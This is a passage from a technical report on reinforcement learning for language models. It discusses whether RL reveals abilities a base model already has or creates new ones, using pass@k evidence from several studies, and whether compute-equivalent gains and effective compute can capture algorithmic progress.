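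Xin also compared base models with their post-trained versions. The table gives the share of attempts in which every written step was right up to a chosen point:

| Qwen3 model | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 22% | 23% |
| 1.7 billion | 53% | 93% |
| 4 billion | 97% | 96% |

Post-training made a large difference only to the middle model, whose final answers on problems with 24 swaps went from 3% right to 45%. The smallest model was apparently too weak to benefit, and the largest of the three had almost no room to improve on this task. Post-training can also make a model worse, as when an 8-billion-parameter model fell from 98% to 89% on the measure in the table. The comparison covers everything Qwen's developers did after pretraining, so it doesn't show how much RL contributed.

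A model with fewer parameters doesn't necessarily take much less compute to train. Every Qwen3 model in Xin's comparison was trained on 36 trillion tokens. By the six-operations rule, the 4-billion-parameter model took about 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a third of the compute used to train the largest PaLM model, which had 135 times as many parameters. So part of the fall in the minimum size came from training small models on many more tokens.

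### Getting a small model ready

Better data also lowers the requirement. *DeepSeek-R1* contains a counterexample to its own account of the failed 7-billion-parameter model. Qwen2-Math-7B, a mathematics model of about the same size, scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 after DeepSeek applied RL to it, while the version post-trained by Qwen's developers scored 7.9%. The base model came out before OpenAI's o1, so it couldn't have learned long reasoning from the outputs of reasoning models. Seven billion parameters were therefore enough for RL to work on these problems when the base model had learned enough mathematics.

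In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) tested RL at much lower pretraining compute. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on a mix that was 20% mathematics and applied RL to copies saved along the way. After 4 billion tokens of pretraining, or about 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP, RL raised the model's score on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%. That amount of compute is roughly a thousandth of the amount at which GPT-3 models began to do arithmetic reliably enough to show a jump. Some runs that started RL this early failed to improve, depending on the random seed, and the 18% comes from runs that worked.

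One team found that early RL helped little in chess, and another found that it helped a lot on GSM8K. These results don't necessarily conflict, because "early" means something different for each task. A model that solves 2% of school word problems has about a 28% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, so RL has some correct answers to reinforce. Bansal and colleagues also found that early RL was less effective on harder mathematics problems.

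They then tried two ways to improve RL on the harder problems. One was to use a model with 4 billion parameters, trained on the same 50 billion tokens. The other was to keep the 1-billion-parameter model and add 10 billion tokens rich in mathematics and reasoning. The larger model scored higher than the original both before and after RL, but it gained no more from RL than the original did. The small model with the extra data gained substantially more, although by the six-operations rule its pretraining took only 30% as much compute as the larger model's. Ranking the two models by pretraining compute would therefore have wrongly predicted that the larger one would gain more from RL.

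Midtraining can supply such data late in pretraining. Xin's tests included OLMo 2, whose developers released copies from different points in training. The 7-billion-parameter model got its written steps right in 3% of attempts after 2.9 trillion tokens, and in 20% after the rest of pretraining and midtraining. Some of that gain may come from the roughly one trillion additional tokens of ordinary pretraining. The much smaller Qwen3 base model, with 1.7 billion parameters, got its steps right in 53% of attempts.

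Developers can also make the problems easier to start on. Qu and colleagues gave a model the first part of a human-written solution and let it finish the problem. This produced enough successes for RL to work, and the model also got better at the same problems without the hint. Within 16 attempts, it solved about 10% more of the hard training problems. Two other, more obvious remedies had failed. Rewarding the model for more varied answers made its output increasingly random, and mixing in easier problems made it improve mainly on those.

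*Cog-DRIFT* (2026) reports a similar result for problems that a model had failed 64 times in a row. RL on the original problems brought little or no improvement. Restating them in easier formats raised the success rate, and after training on the successful answers, the model also did better on the originals. However, training on the separate skills that a problem needs may not be enough. Qu (2026) found in *Primitives and Paths* that RL can still fail if the model never produces a complete solution.

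These methods all make a model more likely to produce a right answer during training, and none of them needs more parameters. A developer can measure that likelihood before starting RL. Bansal and colleagues found that the more test problems a base model solved at least once in a fixed number of attempts, the better it generally did after RL, including across models with different pretraining data or sizes.

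## Whether reinforcement learning reveals abilities or creates them

Bansal and colleagues found that a base model's occasional successes are a good guide to how much RL will improve it. If RL only makes those successes reliable, which researchers call elicitation, evaluators can find a model's ceiling before post-training by giving the base model enough attempts at each problem. Testing the base model can't establish a ceiling if RL can also give it abilities it couldn't reach before, which researchers call creation.

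Reinforcement learning can cause a jump in capability even if it only reveals abilities the model already has. A model that used to solve a problem in 1% of attempts and now solves it in 90% is far more useful, and the extra training may have taken little compute. So the large gain from GPT-4o to o3 doesn't show whether reinforcement learning created new abilities. Pachocki thinks today's techniques mostly harness intelligence from pretraining, which is close to the position that reinforcement learning reveals existing abilities.

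### Where to draw the line

A language model gives every possible sequence of tokens some probability, so in principle it can write any answer. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) therefore defines elicitation and creation in terms of a model's "accessible support", the set of behaviours it can produce in practice with a limited budget for sampling, search and training. Post-training counts as elicitation if it makes behaviours within this set more reliable, and as creation if it brings new behaviours into the set.

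Suppose a base model solves a problem once in a million attempts. Its chance of at least one success depends on how many attempts it gets:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 63% |
| 3 million | 95% |

An evaluator who allowed 1,024 attempts would put this solution outside the accessible support and count training that made it reliable as creation, but one who allowed three million would count the same training as elicitation. A large developer could make three million attempts at one important problem. In the earlier example of a model with 70 billion parameters, three million answers of 10,000 tokens each would take less than 0.1% of the model's training compute. Doing this for a thousand problems would take about two-thirds of the training compute. Li and Liu accept that the line between elicitation and creation depends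 on the number of attempts, the sampling settings and the grading method, so a claim of creation means little without a stated number of attempts.

It also matters why a solution is rare. A solution might depend on one idea that the model has a one-in-a-million chance of producing, or it might take 20 steps that the model gets right half the time each, which gives about the same odds (0.5^20). But someone who could check each step and retry it would get through the 20 steps in about 40 step attempts. Li and Liu distinguish rare solutions that repeated sampling produces in full from solutions behind a "barrier", where the model has to sustain a chain of unlikely steps. They count making the first kind reliable as elicitation. Getting past a barrier usually takes something extra, such as search, tools or rewards for intermediate steps. The 20-step solution arguably fits both descriptions.

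Making rare solutions more likely can produce very sudden changes. Many RL methods penalise a model for moving away from the version it started as. Li and Liu show that the best trade-off between reward and penalty gives each answer a new probability in proportion to

old probability × e^(R / β)

R is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the penalty. If right answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, the once-in-a-million solution reaches a probability of 2% at β = 0.1 and 99.8% at β = 0.05.

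This formula describes an ideal end point. In actual training, the model has to produce a correct solution before RL can reinforce it. With 16 attempts per visit to a problem, the model would find this solution about once in 62,500 visits. If a model can reliably solve such a problem after RL, it probably learned how from easier problems.

### Base models catch up when they get more attempts

The main evidence for elicitation uses pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared RL-trained models with their base models. The mathematics tests used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, on six benchmarks from GSM8K to AIME 2024. Other tests covered programming and mathematics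 problems with images. The largest k was typically 128 or 256, and 1,024 on the hardest competitions.

The RL-trained models always did better on the first attempt. As the number of attempts per problem grew into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its RL-trained version solved 19, all of them among those 23.

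The team also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 competition problems and tested it as training went on:

| RL rounds | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

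The first-attempt score on new problems almost tripled, while the share the model could solve at all fell by five points. Both can happen because RL doesn't help every problem equally. In this invented example, the model learns to solve problem A reliably and loses a rare way of solving problem B:

| | Problem A, per attempt | Problem B, per attempt | Average pass@1 | Average pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
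| Base model | 30% | 2% | 16% | 96% |
| After RL | 95% | 0% | 48% | 50% |

Problem B seldom produces a success during training, so little protects the rare approach while the model adapts to problem A.

Yue and colleagues conclude that RL makes models better at finding solutions they could already produce. As further evidence, they found that the base model gave fairly high probabilities to the reasoning its RL-trained version wrote, although they checked only two problems. But a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1's solutions beat its base model at every k they tested, so distillation had apparently taught it solutions the base model couldn't reach.

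The narrowing is less consistent than the gain on the first attempt. Three of the six RL algorithms the team compared ended up with pass@256 on new problems less than a point above the base model's. On MATH500, an easier test, pass@256 stayed at about 96% throughout the 450 rounds.

### Lucky guesses, large budgets and short runs

With enough attempts, a model can get a right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that the models solved in under 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, the base model had valid reasoning at least once for 24 of 25 such problems, and the RL-trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, the base model did for five of six and the RL-trained model for four of six. Lucky guesses inflated both models'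 scores, and six problems are too few to rule out that such guesses helped the base model more. But the base models also caught up with the RL-trained ones in programming, where a solution has to pass a set of tests and guessing hardly ever works.

Another objection is that pass@256 has little to do with practical use, because a user who gets 256 answers, one of them right, still has to find the right one. Yue and colleagues reply that they use pass@k to find out what a model can reach, not how useful it is. That reply is fair if the goal is to estimate what RL could make reliable, and drawing many samples is also practical wherever a program can check the answers. Without an automatic check, though, evaluators can hardly measure pass@256. The elicitation argument therefore has the least evidence on open-ended work, such as research or long projects, where evaluators would most like to know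 what a model can reach.

The training runs were also short. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for more than 10,000 rounds, while the longest run in the table above had 450. Pass@256 declined over those 450 rounds, but some of this narrowing may come from overusing a small set of problems rather than from longer training itself. With 128 problems per round and only 2,000 in total, the model saw each problem about 29 times, and by the end its first-attempt score was 14 points higher on those problems than on new ones. When the team sampled 32 answers per problem instead of eight, pass@128 improved slightly, though the base model still scored higher. The team leaves open whether much larger RL runs would change the result.

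### Longer training

*ProRL* (2025), by researchers at Nvidia, argues that prolonged RL expands what a model can solve. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) reports that the method did well on synthetic reasoning tasks where base models were weak.

A second Nvidia report, *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), describes such a run in detail. The team used about 16,000 GPU-hours to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. The training set had 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. Without intervention, training eventually became unstable or stopped improving, so the team interrupted it several times to reset the penalty. After each reset, the model was penalised for moving away from a recent version of itself instead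 of the original. In Li and Liu's formula, each reset multiplies the probabilities by another factor of e^(R / β), so a model can end up much further from its starting point.

First-attempt scores rose by about 15 points in mathematics, 14 in programming and 55 on logic puzzles. Part of the gain on puzzles came from better formatting. The original model failed even simple arithmetic puzzles because it often put its answers in the wrong kind of brackets. On some harder kinds of puzzle, the model often made no meaningful progress, which Liu and colleagues attribute to missing reasoning skills or background knowledge.

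These results show that RL can keep improving a model for much longer than Yue and colleagues trained theirs. They don't show whether the abilities were new, because the report doesn't compare performance at large k. A model that learned to reliably solve puzzles it had previously solved once in a hundred attempts would show the same kind of gain. It is also hard to say what RL alone can do, because distillation had already given the model some of R1's abilities.

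### Combining known skills

A cleaner test uses a task that the model can't have seen in pretraining. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) invented functions that change strings of letters. One function might reverse a string, and another might double every letter. Applying the first to "cat" gives "tac", and applying the second to that gives "ttaacc". The model first learned the individual functions through next-token prediction. The team then trained it with RL, without worked solutions, either on problems that used a single function or on problems that applied one function to the result of another.

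RL on single functions made the model very good at them but didn't teach it to combine them. After RL on simple combinations, the model could also handle more complex ones than it had trained on. The ability to combine carried over to a completely different task, as long as the model had already learned that task's basic operations.

Yuan and colleagues also measured pass@k. They argue that base models catch up at large k mainly on tasks where they already have a decent pass@k. If the base model can solve nearly every problem on a test within 256 attempts, the test can't show whether RL has added anything, and developers cover mathematics and programming heavily in pretraining.

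Other experiments also suggest that models need to practise combining skills. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained with RL on separate mathematical skills often scored above 69% on each, but almost always failed problems that needed two together. The training included no such problems, so these failures don't show that RL cannot create abilities. Yuan and colleagues got the same result when they trained a model on single functions only. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise reports that training on combined tasks improves the separate skills more than training on separate skills improves the combined tasks.

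Models seem to learn more from RL than how to handle longer problems. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studied Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. After RL, models solved games with more numbers than they had trained on and used arrangements of operations they had not seen in training. They learned arrangements that split the work evenly before those with long chains of dependent steps, and some of the chains stayed difficult. A single pass@k score would not show this difference between types of arrangement.

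RL can also improve such skills suddenly. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model with 4 billion parameters learned to write programs that simulate bouncing objects. The share of programs that passed all their tests jumped near round 200 of 300. Programs that passed only some tests counted as failures, so this measure may hide smoother progress. The trained model could combine the kinds of motion it had learned, but its success on qualitatively new kinds stayed near zero.

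*Select and Improve* (2026) describes an experiment whose result seems to contradict Yuan and colleagues. RL taught a model to solve chains of three to five arithmetic problems, but only if its earlier fine-tuning had included some chains of two. Without those examples, RL brought no improvement, even though the model could do every individual step.

### Controlling what the model knew beforehand

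With ordinary models, nobody knows exactly what the pretraining data contained, so an apparently new ability may be an old one that testers missed. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by pretraining small models, with 100 million parameters, entirely on artificial word problems. This let them control the number of arithmetic operations in each problem and the story around it. They counted an answer as correct only if every step was right, which excluded lucky guesses.

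Pretraining covered problems with two to ten operations. The team then applied RL to copies of the model, using a different range of difficulty for each, and measured pass@128. On problems from the pretraining range, RL improved the first attempt but never raised pass@128, as Yue and colleagues had found on ordinary benchmarks. On harder problems, pass@128 rose by up to 42% when RL used problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could occasionally solve. RL was much less effective when it used problems the base model had already mastered, or problems of 17 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved.

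The gains extended to problems of 15 to 20 operations, where the base model's pass@128 was close to zero. RL can't have picked out rare successes on these problems, because it trained the model only on problems of 11 to 14 operations. This is creation by Li and Liu's definition with a budget of 128 attempts, though the base model might have solved some of the problems with a much larger budget. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* describes a test of this kind, also with known pretraining data, in which a model solved new problems after RL that the pretrained model rarely solved even with far more attempts.

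Zhang and colleagues also varied how much of the pretraining data covered a second problem setting. Most of the pretraining problems used one setting, such as animals in a zoo. The second setting, such as teachers in a school, appeared only in the simplest two-operation problems. When these problems made up 0.1% of the data or less, RL failed to carry the model's skills over to the second setting. When they made up 1%, RL worked even on 20-operation problems. Swapping 1% of the pretraining data changes neither the number of parameters nor the number of tokens, so two models could have identical pretraining compute and respond very differently to RL.

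These results come from very small models on a single type of problem, so the exact percentages probably don't apply elsewhere. But the results explain why earlier experiments had different results. Yue and colleagues mostly tested models on material that pretraining had covered well, while Yuan and colleagues chose a task that it hadn't covered.

### Component skills and complete solutions

Qu proposes measuring two things before RL: whether a model can carry out each step of a solution on its own, and whether it ever produces a complete solution. If it can do both, RL only has to make the complete solutions more frequent. If it can do the steps but almost never combines them, the problem is composition. If it lacks some of the steps, it needs more data before RL is likely to help.

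To test this, Qu used two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, with 10 wrapping round to 0. Problems combined two to four operations, using each kind at least once. Three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters received different fine-tuning and then identical RL. These are the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B on new problems:

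| Fine-tuning before RL | pass@1 before RL | pass@1 after RL | pass@64 before RL | pass@64 after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both operations, separately | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The same, plus 100 combined examples | 5% | 31% | 7% | 32% |
| The same, plus 300 combined examples | 19% | 87% | 53% | 97% |

In the top row, the model performed each operation perfectly but never produced a complete solution, so RL had no effect. RL began to work after a few hundred examples that combined the operations were added. In the bottom row, RL raised pass@64 by 44 points, which means it broadened the range of problems the model could solve rather than narrowing it.

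A Gemma model that had learned the two operations separately also failed all 150 test problems in 64 attempts each, but in its case RL raised the first-attempt score to an average of 48%. Qu looked back at the training problems and found that the base model had solved six out of 2,000 at least once in 64 attempts, which suggests a success rate of roughly one in 20,000. At that rate, the 9,600 attempts on the test problems would more often than not have produced no correct answers. An evaluator would have concluded that the base model couldn't do the task, although it succeeded just often enough for RL to work.

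This may also explain why *Select and Improve* conflicts with Yuan and colleagues. A model that combines skills correctly once in 20,000 attempts looks the same in most tests as one that never does, but only the first produces correct attempts for RL to reward.

Testing the separate skills can mislead evaluators too. Some of Qu's models were trained on the second operation only within 300 combined examples. They scored almost zero when tested on it alone, yet after RL they solved 17% to 40% of the combined problems on the first attempt. Qu concludes that the experiments don't yet show that testing component skills works better than looking for complete solutions.

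### What larger models stand to lose

The experiments on composition used small models and artificial tasks. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 publicly available base models, with 3 to 35 billion active parameters, with the finished versions their developers released. The tasks required models to use tools over several turns, for instance to find and buy a suitable product on WebShop, a simulated shopping site. Developers are widely thought to teach such skills mainly in post-training, so post-training seemed more likely to create new abilities here than in mathematics. The tests also check a model's actions along the way, which makes lucky successes less likely.

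The finished versions were better on the first attempt, but within 128 attempts most of the base models caught up. On WebShop, the outcome depended on size. The finished version of Google's Gemma 4 with 4 billion parameters stayed ahead of its base model all the way to 128 attempts, whereas the 31-billion-parameter base model overtook its finished version after about three. Oh and colleagues sorted the larger model's tasks by how often it succeeded in 128 attempts:

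| Gemma 4 31B on WebShop | Always solved | Sometimes solved | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0% | 88% | 12% |
| Finished version | 26% | 30% | 44% |

Post-training had made the model completely reliable on a quarter of the tasks, but the share it never solved had more than tripled. Oh and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more ways of solving a task in pretraining and so have more to lose than small models, which have little. Post-training can thus increase the number of tasks a small model solves within a realistic budget and reduce it for a large one.

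The "sharpening tax" in the title measures how much less a model gains from extra attempts after post-training than before it. The tax was positive in 36 of 42 combinations of model and benchmark at 128 attempts, but the base model didn't necessarily solve more tasks in all 36. Suppose a base model solves 20%, 36% and 49% of tasks with one, two and three attempts, and its post-trained version solves 50%, 60% and 63%. The tax is positive because the post-trained version gains less from retrying, even though it solves more tasks at each number of attempts.

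The comparison also puts the finished models at a disadvantage, because Oh and colleagues turned off long reasoning in the main tests, and long reasoning accounts for much of what RL adds. Nobody can attribute the results to RL alone, because the developers haven't published their full training recipes, and some may have included tool use in pretraining or used distillation in post-training.

Standard RL raised a 7-billion-parameter model's first-attempt score on Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes, from 21% to 47% but lowered its pass@128 from 77% to 55%. When the training made the model's attempts more random on puzzles it kept failing and less random on easy ones, the scores rose to 61% and 70% respectively. Pass@128 was still below the original 77%, but the smaller drop shows that the loss depends partly on the training method.

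Evaluators have to test a base model carefully even if they only want to know what it can already do. Base models often fail to use tools in the required format, so Oh and colleagues gave them simple instructions and accepted commands in a looser format. This raised the average pass@32 of eight base models on the tool-use benchmark BFCL from 15% to 49%. Without that help, post-training would have appeared to account for far more of the finished models' ability.

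## Whether one compute multiplier can capture these gains

Researchers often correct for differences in method by multiplying training compute by a factor for how good the methods are. With this correction, compute would still work as a measure if a single factor could cover better pretraining, reinforcement learning and everything else.

The factor for one method is its compute-equivalent gain. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, calculate it by measuring how well a model trained with compute C performs once it has the method. They then estimate C′, the compute a model would need to perform equally well without the method. The gain is

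compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

Effective compute applies the same idea to a whole system:

effective compute = compute-equivalent gain × training compute

Here the gain covers all of the developer's improvements over a fixed set of older methods. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP and a gain of 8 has an effective compute of 8 × 10^25 FLOP, so in principle it matches a model trained using the older methods with eight times as many operations.

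The earlier estimate that pretraining could have reached o1's score with five to 35 times GPT-4o's compute was a compute-equivalent gain. Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning models brought a compute-equivalent gain of roughly 10 on science and mathematics benchmarks.

### The first broad survey

Davidson and colleagues surveyed ways to improve a model after its initial training. They called these "post-training enhancements", a broader term than "post-training", because many of them don't change the model's parameters. They sorted the methods into five types: teaching a model to use tools, writing better prompts, scaffolding (programs that divide a task among copies of a model), choosing among several candidate solutions, and producing better data for fine-tuning.

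| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Inference cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer: fine-tuning to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| A second model picks the best of 100 solutions | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | 0.05% | 200 times |
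| Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | About 10 | 2.5% | Unchanged |
| InstructGPT: fine-tuning on instructions and human preferences | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other tests | 0.3% | Unchanged |

Most of the gains that could be estimated were equivalent to using more than 5 times the training compute, and several were equivalent to using more than 20 times. Fine-tuning usually used less than 1% of the original training compute.

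Many of the figures are lower bounds because they come from published results rather than new experiments. For example, Toolformer, with 6.7 billion parameters, beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain was equivalent to at least a 20-fold increase in training compute, but nobody had tested a larger model to find out how much greater it was.

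Davidson and colleagues warn that a method with a gain of 5 on one benchmark isn't necessarily as useful as five times the compute, because extra pretraining tends to help with everything. They also left open how the gains change with scale and what happens when developers combine methods. Later researchers have studied both questions, mostly with controlled pretraining experiments. Others have estimated a single yearly factor for the whole field.

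### What a ranking by effective compute requires

Effective compute can rank any two systems only if capability fits on one scale and every improvement is equivalent to multiplying compute by some finite factor. Each method's factor must also be the same at every amount of compute, and the factors must multiply when a developer combines methods.

In this invented example, pretraining adds 10 points to a capability index for every tenfold increase in compute. A developer then applies the same RL method to a small base model and a large one, using a negligible amount of extra compute:

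| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 10^23 | 10^25 |
| Score before RL | 100 | 120 |
| Score after RL | 101 | 135 |
| Compute-equivalent gain | 1.3 | 32 |
| Effective compute (FLOP) | 1.3 × 10^23 | 3.2 × 10^26 |

A gain of g points is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(g/10), so the multiplier is 1.3 for the small model's one-point gain and 32 for the large model's 15-point gain. Someone who measured the method on the small model and applied 1.3 to both models would expect the large model to score 121 instead of 135. A compromise multiplier of 6.3 would give a prediction that is seven points too high for the small model and seven points too low for the large one.

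Effective compute can still describe both models once someone has tested them, because each score corresponds to some amount of pretraining. But converting the scores into FLOP adds no information about which model is better.

### The benchmark can decide the ranking

InstructGPT's compute multiplier was over 3,900 on one kind of test, but it showed no gain on others. Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text had a multiplier of about 5 on science and engineering benchmarks and more than 67 on mathematics. A single multiplier for either method would depend on how much weight each benchmark is given.

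The choice of metric used to calculate effective compute can reverse a ranking. GPT-4.5 has a lower pretraining loss than o1 but also a lower score on Anthropic's capability index, so it has more effective compute than o1 when the calculation uses loss and less when it uses the index. Thomas Larsen raises this problem in a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. Step-by-step reasoning and scaffolding can greatly improve a model's work without changing its perplexity, which is calculated from loss, so a measure based on perplexity misses these improvements.

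An index that combines many benchmarks avoids the extreme cases, but someone still has to choose the benchmarks. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis that found a second dimension in the scores, which its author named "Claudiness" after the Claude models' strength in code and weakness in vision and mathematics. Two models with the same index score can therefore differ greatly on this second dimension.

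Estimates of algorithmic progress can vary widely even on a single benchmark. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* describes estimates of how quickly the compute needed to reach a given accuracy in image recognition has fallen. The time it took for this compute to halve differed by about a factor of ten, depending on which accuracy the researchers chose.

### Some gains have no finite multiplier

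Converting an improvement into compute only works if the older method could eventually have achieved the same thing. Suppose that pretraining alone can't take a model past 130 points, and that each tenfold increase in compute halves the remaining distance. For a base model that scores 120, RL would then be worth the following:

| Score after RL | Pretraining compute needed to match it |
|---|---|
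| 125 | 10 times as much |
| 127.5 | 100 times as much |
| 129 | 2,100 times as much |
| 129.9 | 4.4 million times as much |
| 130 or more | No amount is enough |

Between 129 and 129.9, the model barely improves, but its effective compute rises two-thousandfold. Larsen similarly argues that if older language model designs stopped improving on some benchmark, switching to a newer design could count as a millionfold increase in effective compute even though the difference in capability was small.

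Nobody knows whether performance on a broad index would level off with more pretraining. On narrow tasks, though, there may be no finite increase in pretraining compute that matches the gain. In Xin's test with letters in boxes, a 4-billion-parameter model that wrote down its steps easily beat a 14-billion-parameter model that didn't. We can't calculate from that result how much pretraining would replace the written steps, or whether any amount would.

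Distillation mainly helps a model catch up with its teacher, so its compute multiplier doesn't carry over to the frontier. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of an earlier model, BERT, with about 3% of BERT's training compute, a multiplier of more than 30. But if the best existing model took 10^25 FLOP to train, distilling it won't produce a better model for the same 10^25 FLOP.

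### How a method's value changes with scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on whether a factor stays constant. It compares two designs of language model. The older one, the LSTM (long short-term memory network), reads one token at a time and carries forward a running summary. The transformer, which nearly all current language models use, can look back at earlier tokens directly.

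The team trained versions of both with between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, then fitted a scaling law to each:

LSTM: L = 1.9 + 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

Transformer: L = 1.9 + 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

A transformer's loss falls faster than an LSTM's as compute grows, so its advantage keeps increasing. An LSTM needs 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to get the reducible part of the loss down to 3.4, and 29 times as much to get it down to 2.5. The loss curves imply a factor of about 77 at the compute budgets of 2017, the year the transformer appeared. Each tenfold increase in compute roughly doubles this factor.

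The multiplier for a method like this depends on the scale and direction of the comparison. According to the fitted curves, a transformer can match an LSTM trained with 10^18 FLOP using about one twenty-fifth of the compute, but an LSTM would need about 90 times as much compute to match a transformer trained with 10^18 FLOP. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* warns that people often confuse these two multipliers.

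Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated the gains to the typical budget of a notable model in 2023, about 10^22 FLOP. Relative to an LSTM, they found a total gain of about 3,360:

| Change | Gain at the 2023 budget |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early transformer | 352 |
| Better balance between parameters and training data | 3.7 |
| All the other changes they counted | 2.6 |

The gains from the new design and the better balance depended on how much compute was used, and together they made up 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain might be only about 20-fold. A small laboratory and a large one could therefore have adopted the same methods over the decade and gained very different amounts.

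The total is uncertain because it relies on a long extrapolation from tiny models. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total could range from 485 to 35,860, even with the curves held fixed at 10^16 FLOP. Epoch AI also notes that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, and that better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent methods do. But the measured difference between LSTMs and transformers doesn't depend on the long extrapolation, and it rules out a constant factor for the switch from one to the other.

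Scale-dependent gains don't have to grow steadily. OpenAI's early scaling laws, known by the name of their lead author, Kaplan, recommended putting most additional compute into more parameters. DeepMind's later Chinchilla work found that parameters and training tokens should grow in equal proportion. Taking the Chinchilla results as correct, the formula that Gundlach and colleagues derive gives these gains from switching:

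| Training compute (FLOP) | Gain from the Chinchilla balance |
|---|---|
| 10^16 | 2.6 |
| 10^18 | 1.1 |
| 10^20 | 1.2 |
| 10^22 | 3.4 |
| 10^24 | 18 |

The two recommendations nearly coincide around 10^18 to 10^20 FLOP, so a test there would have suggested that the choice hardly mattered.

Testing only on small models can also make a useful method look harmful and lead developers to reject it. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) separated "compute-independent" methods, which help at every scale, from "compute-dependent" ones, which help mainly at large scales. They tested some of each on two sizes of a small GPT-style model. The compute-independent methods gave a combined gain of up to 3.5. The compute-dependent ones made the smaller model worse and roughly broke even on the larger one.

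Sanderson and colleagues also estimated the transformer's gain from the translation results in the paper that introduced it. The best earlier English-to-French system took 7.7 × 10^19 FLOP to train, and the smaller transformer matched it with 3.3 × 10^18, a factor of about 23. A larger transformer took 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP and performed about as well as a combination of older models that took 1.2 × 10^21, a factor of about 52. Sanderson and colleagues settled on a range of 20 to 50, which is broadly consistent with Gundlach and colleagues' curves, although the task was different.

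Mixture-of-experts models may be another scale-dependent case. Gundlach and colleagues gave them a constant gain of 2, based on earlier studies. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from the research organisation Forethought, cites two other studies, one with a gain of 7 at 10^22 FLOP and the other with a gain of 20 at 10^20 FLOP. The estimates differ widely, but in both studies the gain grows with compute. Forethought also cites a study that found the opposite effect for filtering out low-quality training text, which helped at small scales, but with enough compute it was best not to filter at all.

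### Why RL is harder to convert into compute

Nobody has published a curve for RL like the one for transformers. Forethought thinks RL is probably strongly scale-dependent, because a model has to succeed sometimes before RL can reinforce its successes, but finds no conclusive evidence. Such a curve is hard to produce partly because RL comes at the end of a long process. An experimenter would have to decide how to handle the pretraining data, midtraining and answer length before varying the compute.

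The earlier results suggest that a curve based on compute alone wouldn't capture the gains from RL. In experiments by Bansal and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues, the gain depended on what the base model had learned from its training data, which compute doesn't measure. A multiplier for RL would therefore need to account for the data and the task as well as the scale.

### Combined gains are often smaller than the product

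If one method halves the compute a developer needs and another cuts it to a third, using both should raise effective compute sixfold. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by undoing four improvements made to the transformer since 2017. Multiplying the individual gains gave 3.55x, but the measured gain from all four together was 1.33x. For the full change from the LSTM to a modern transformer, multiplying gave 21.7x and the measured gain was 7.9x.

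They compare this to putting the engine of a Ford Model T into a modern car. The engine would probably work worse than it did in the Model T, because the other parts don't fit it. Someone who judged modern engines by this test would overestimate their value. In the same way, removing one component from a modern language model can reduce performance by more than that component contributed to overall progress.

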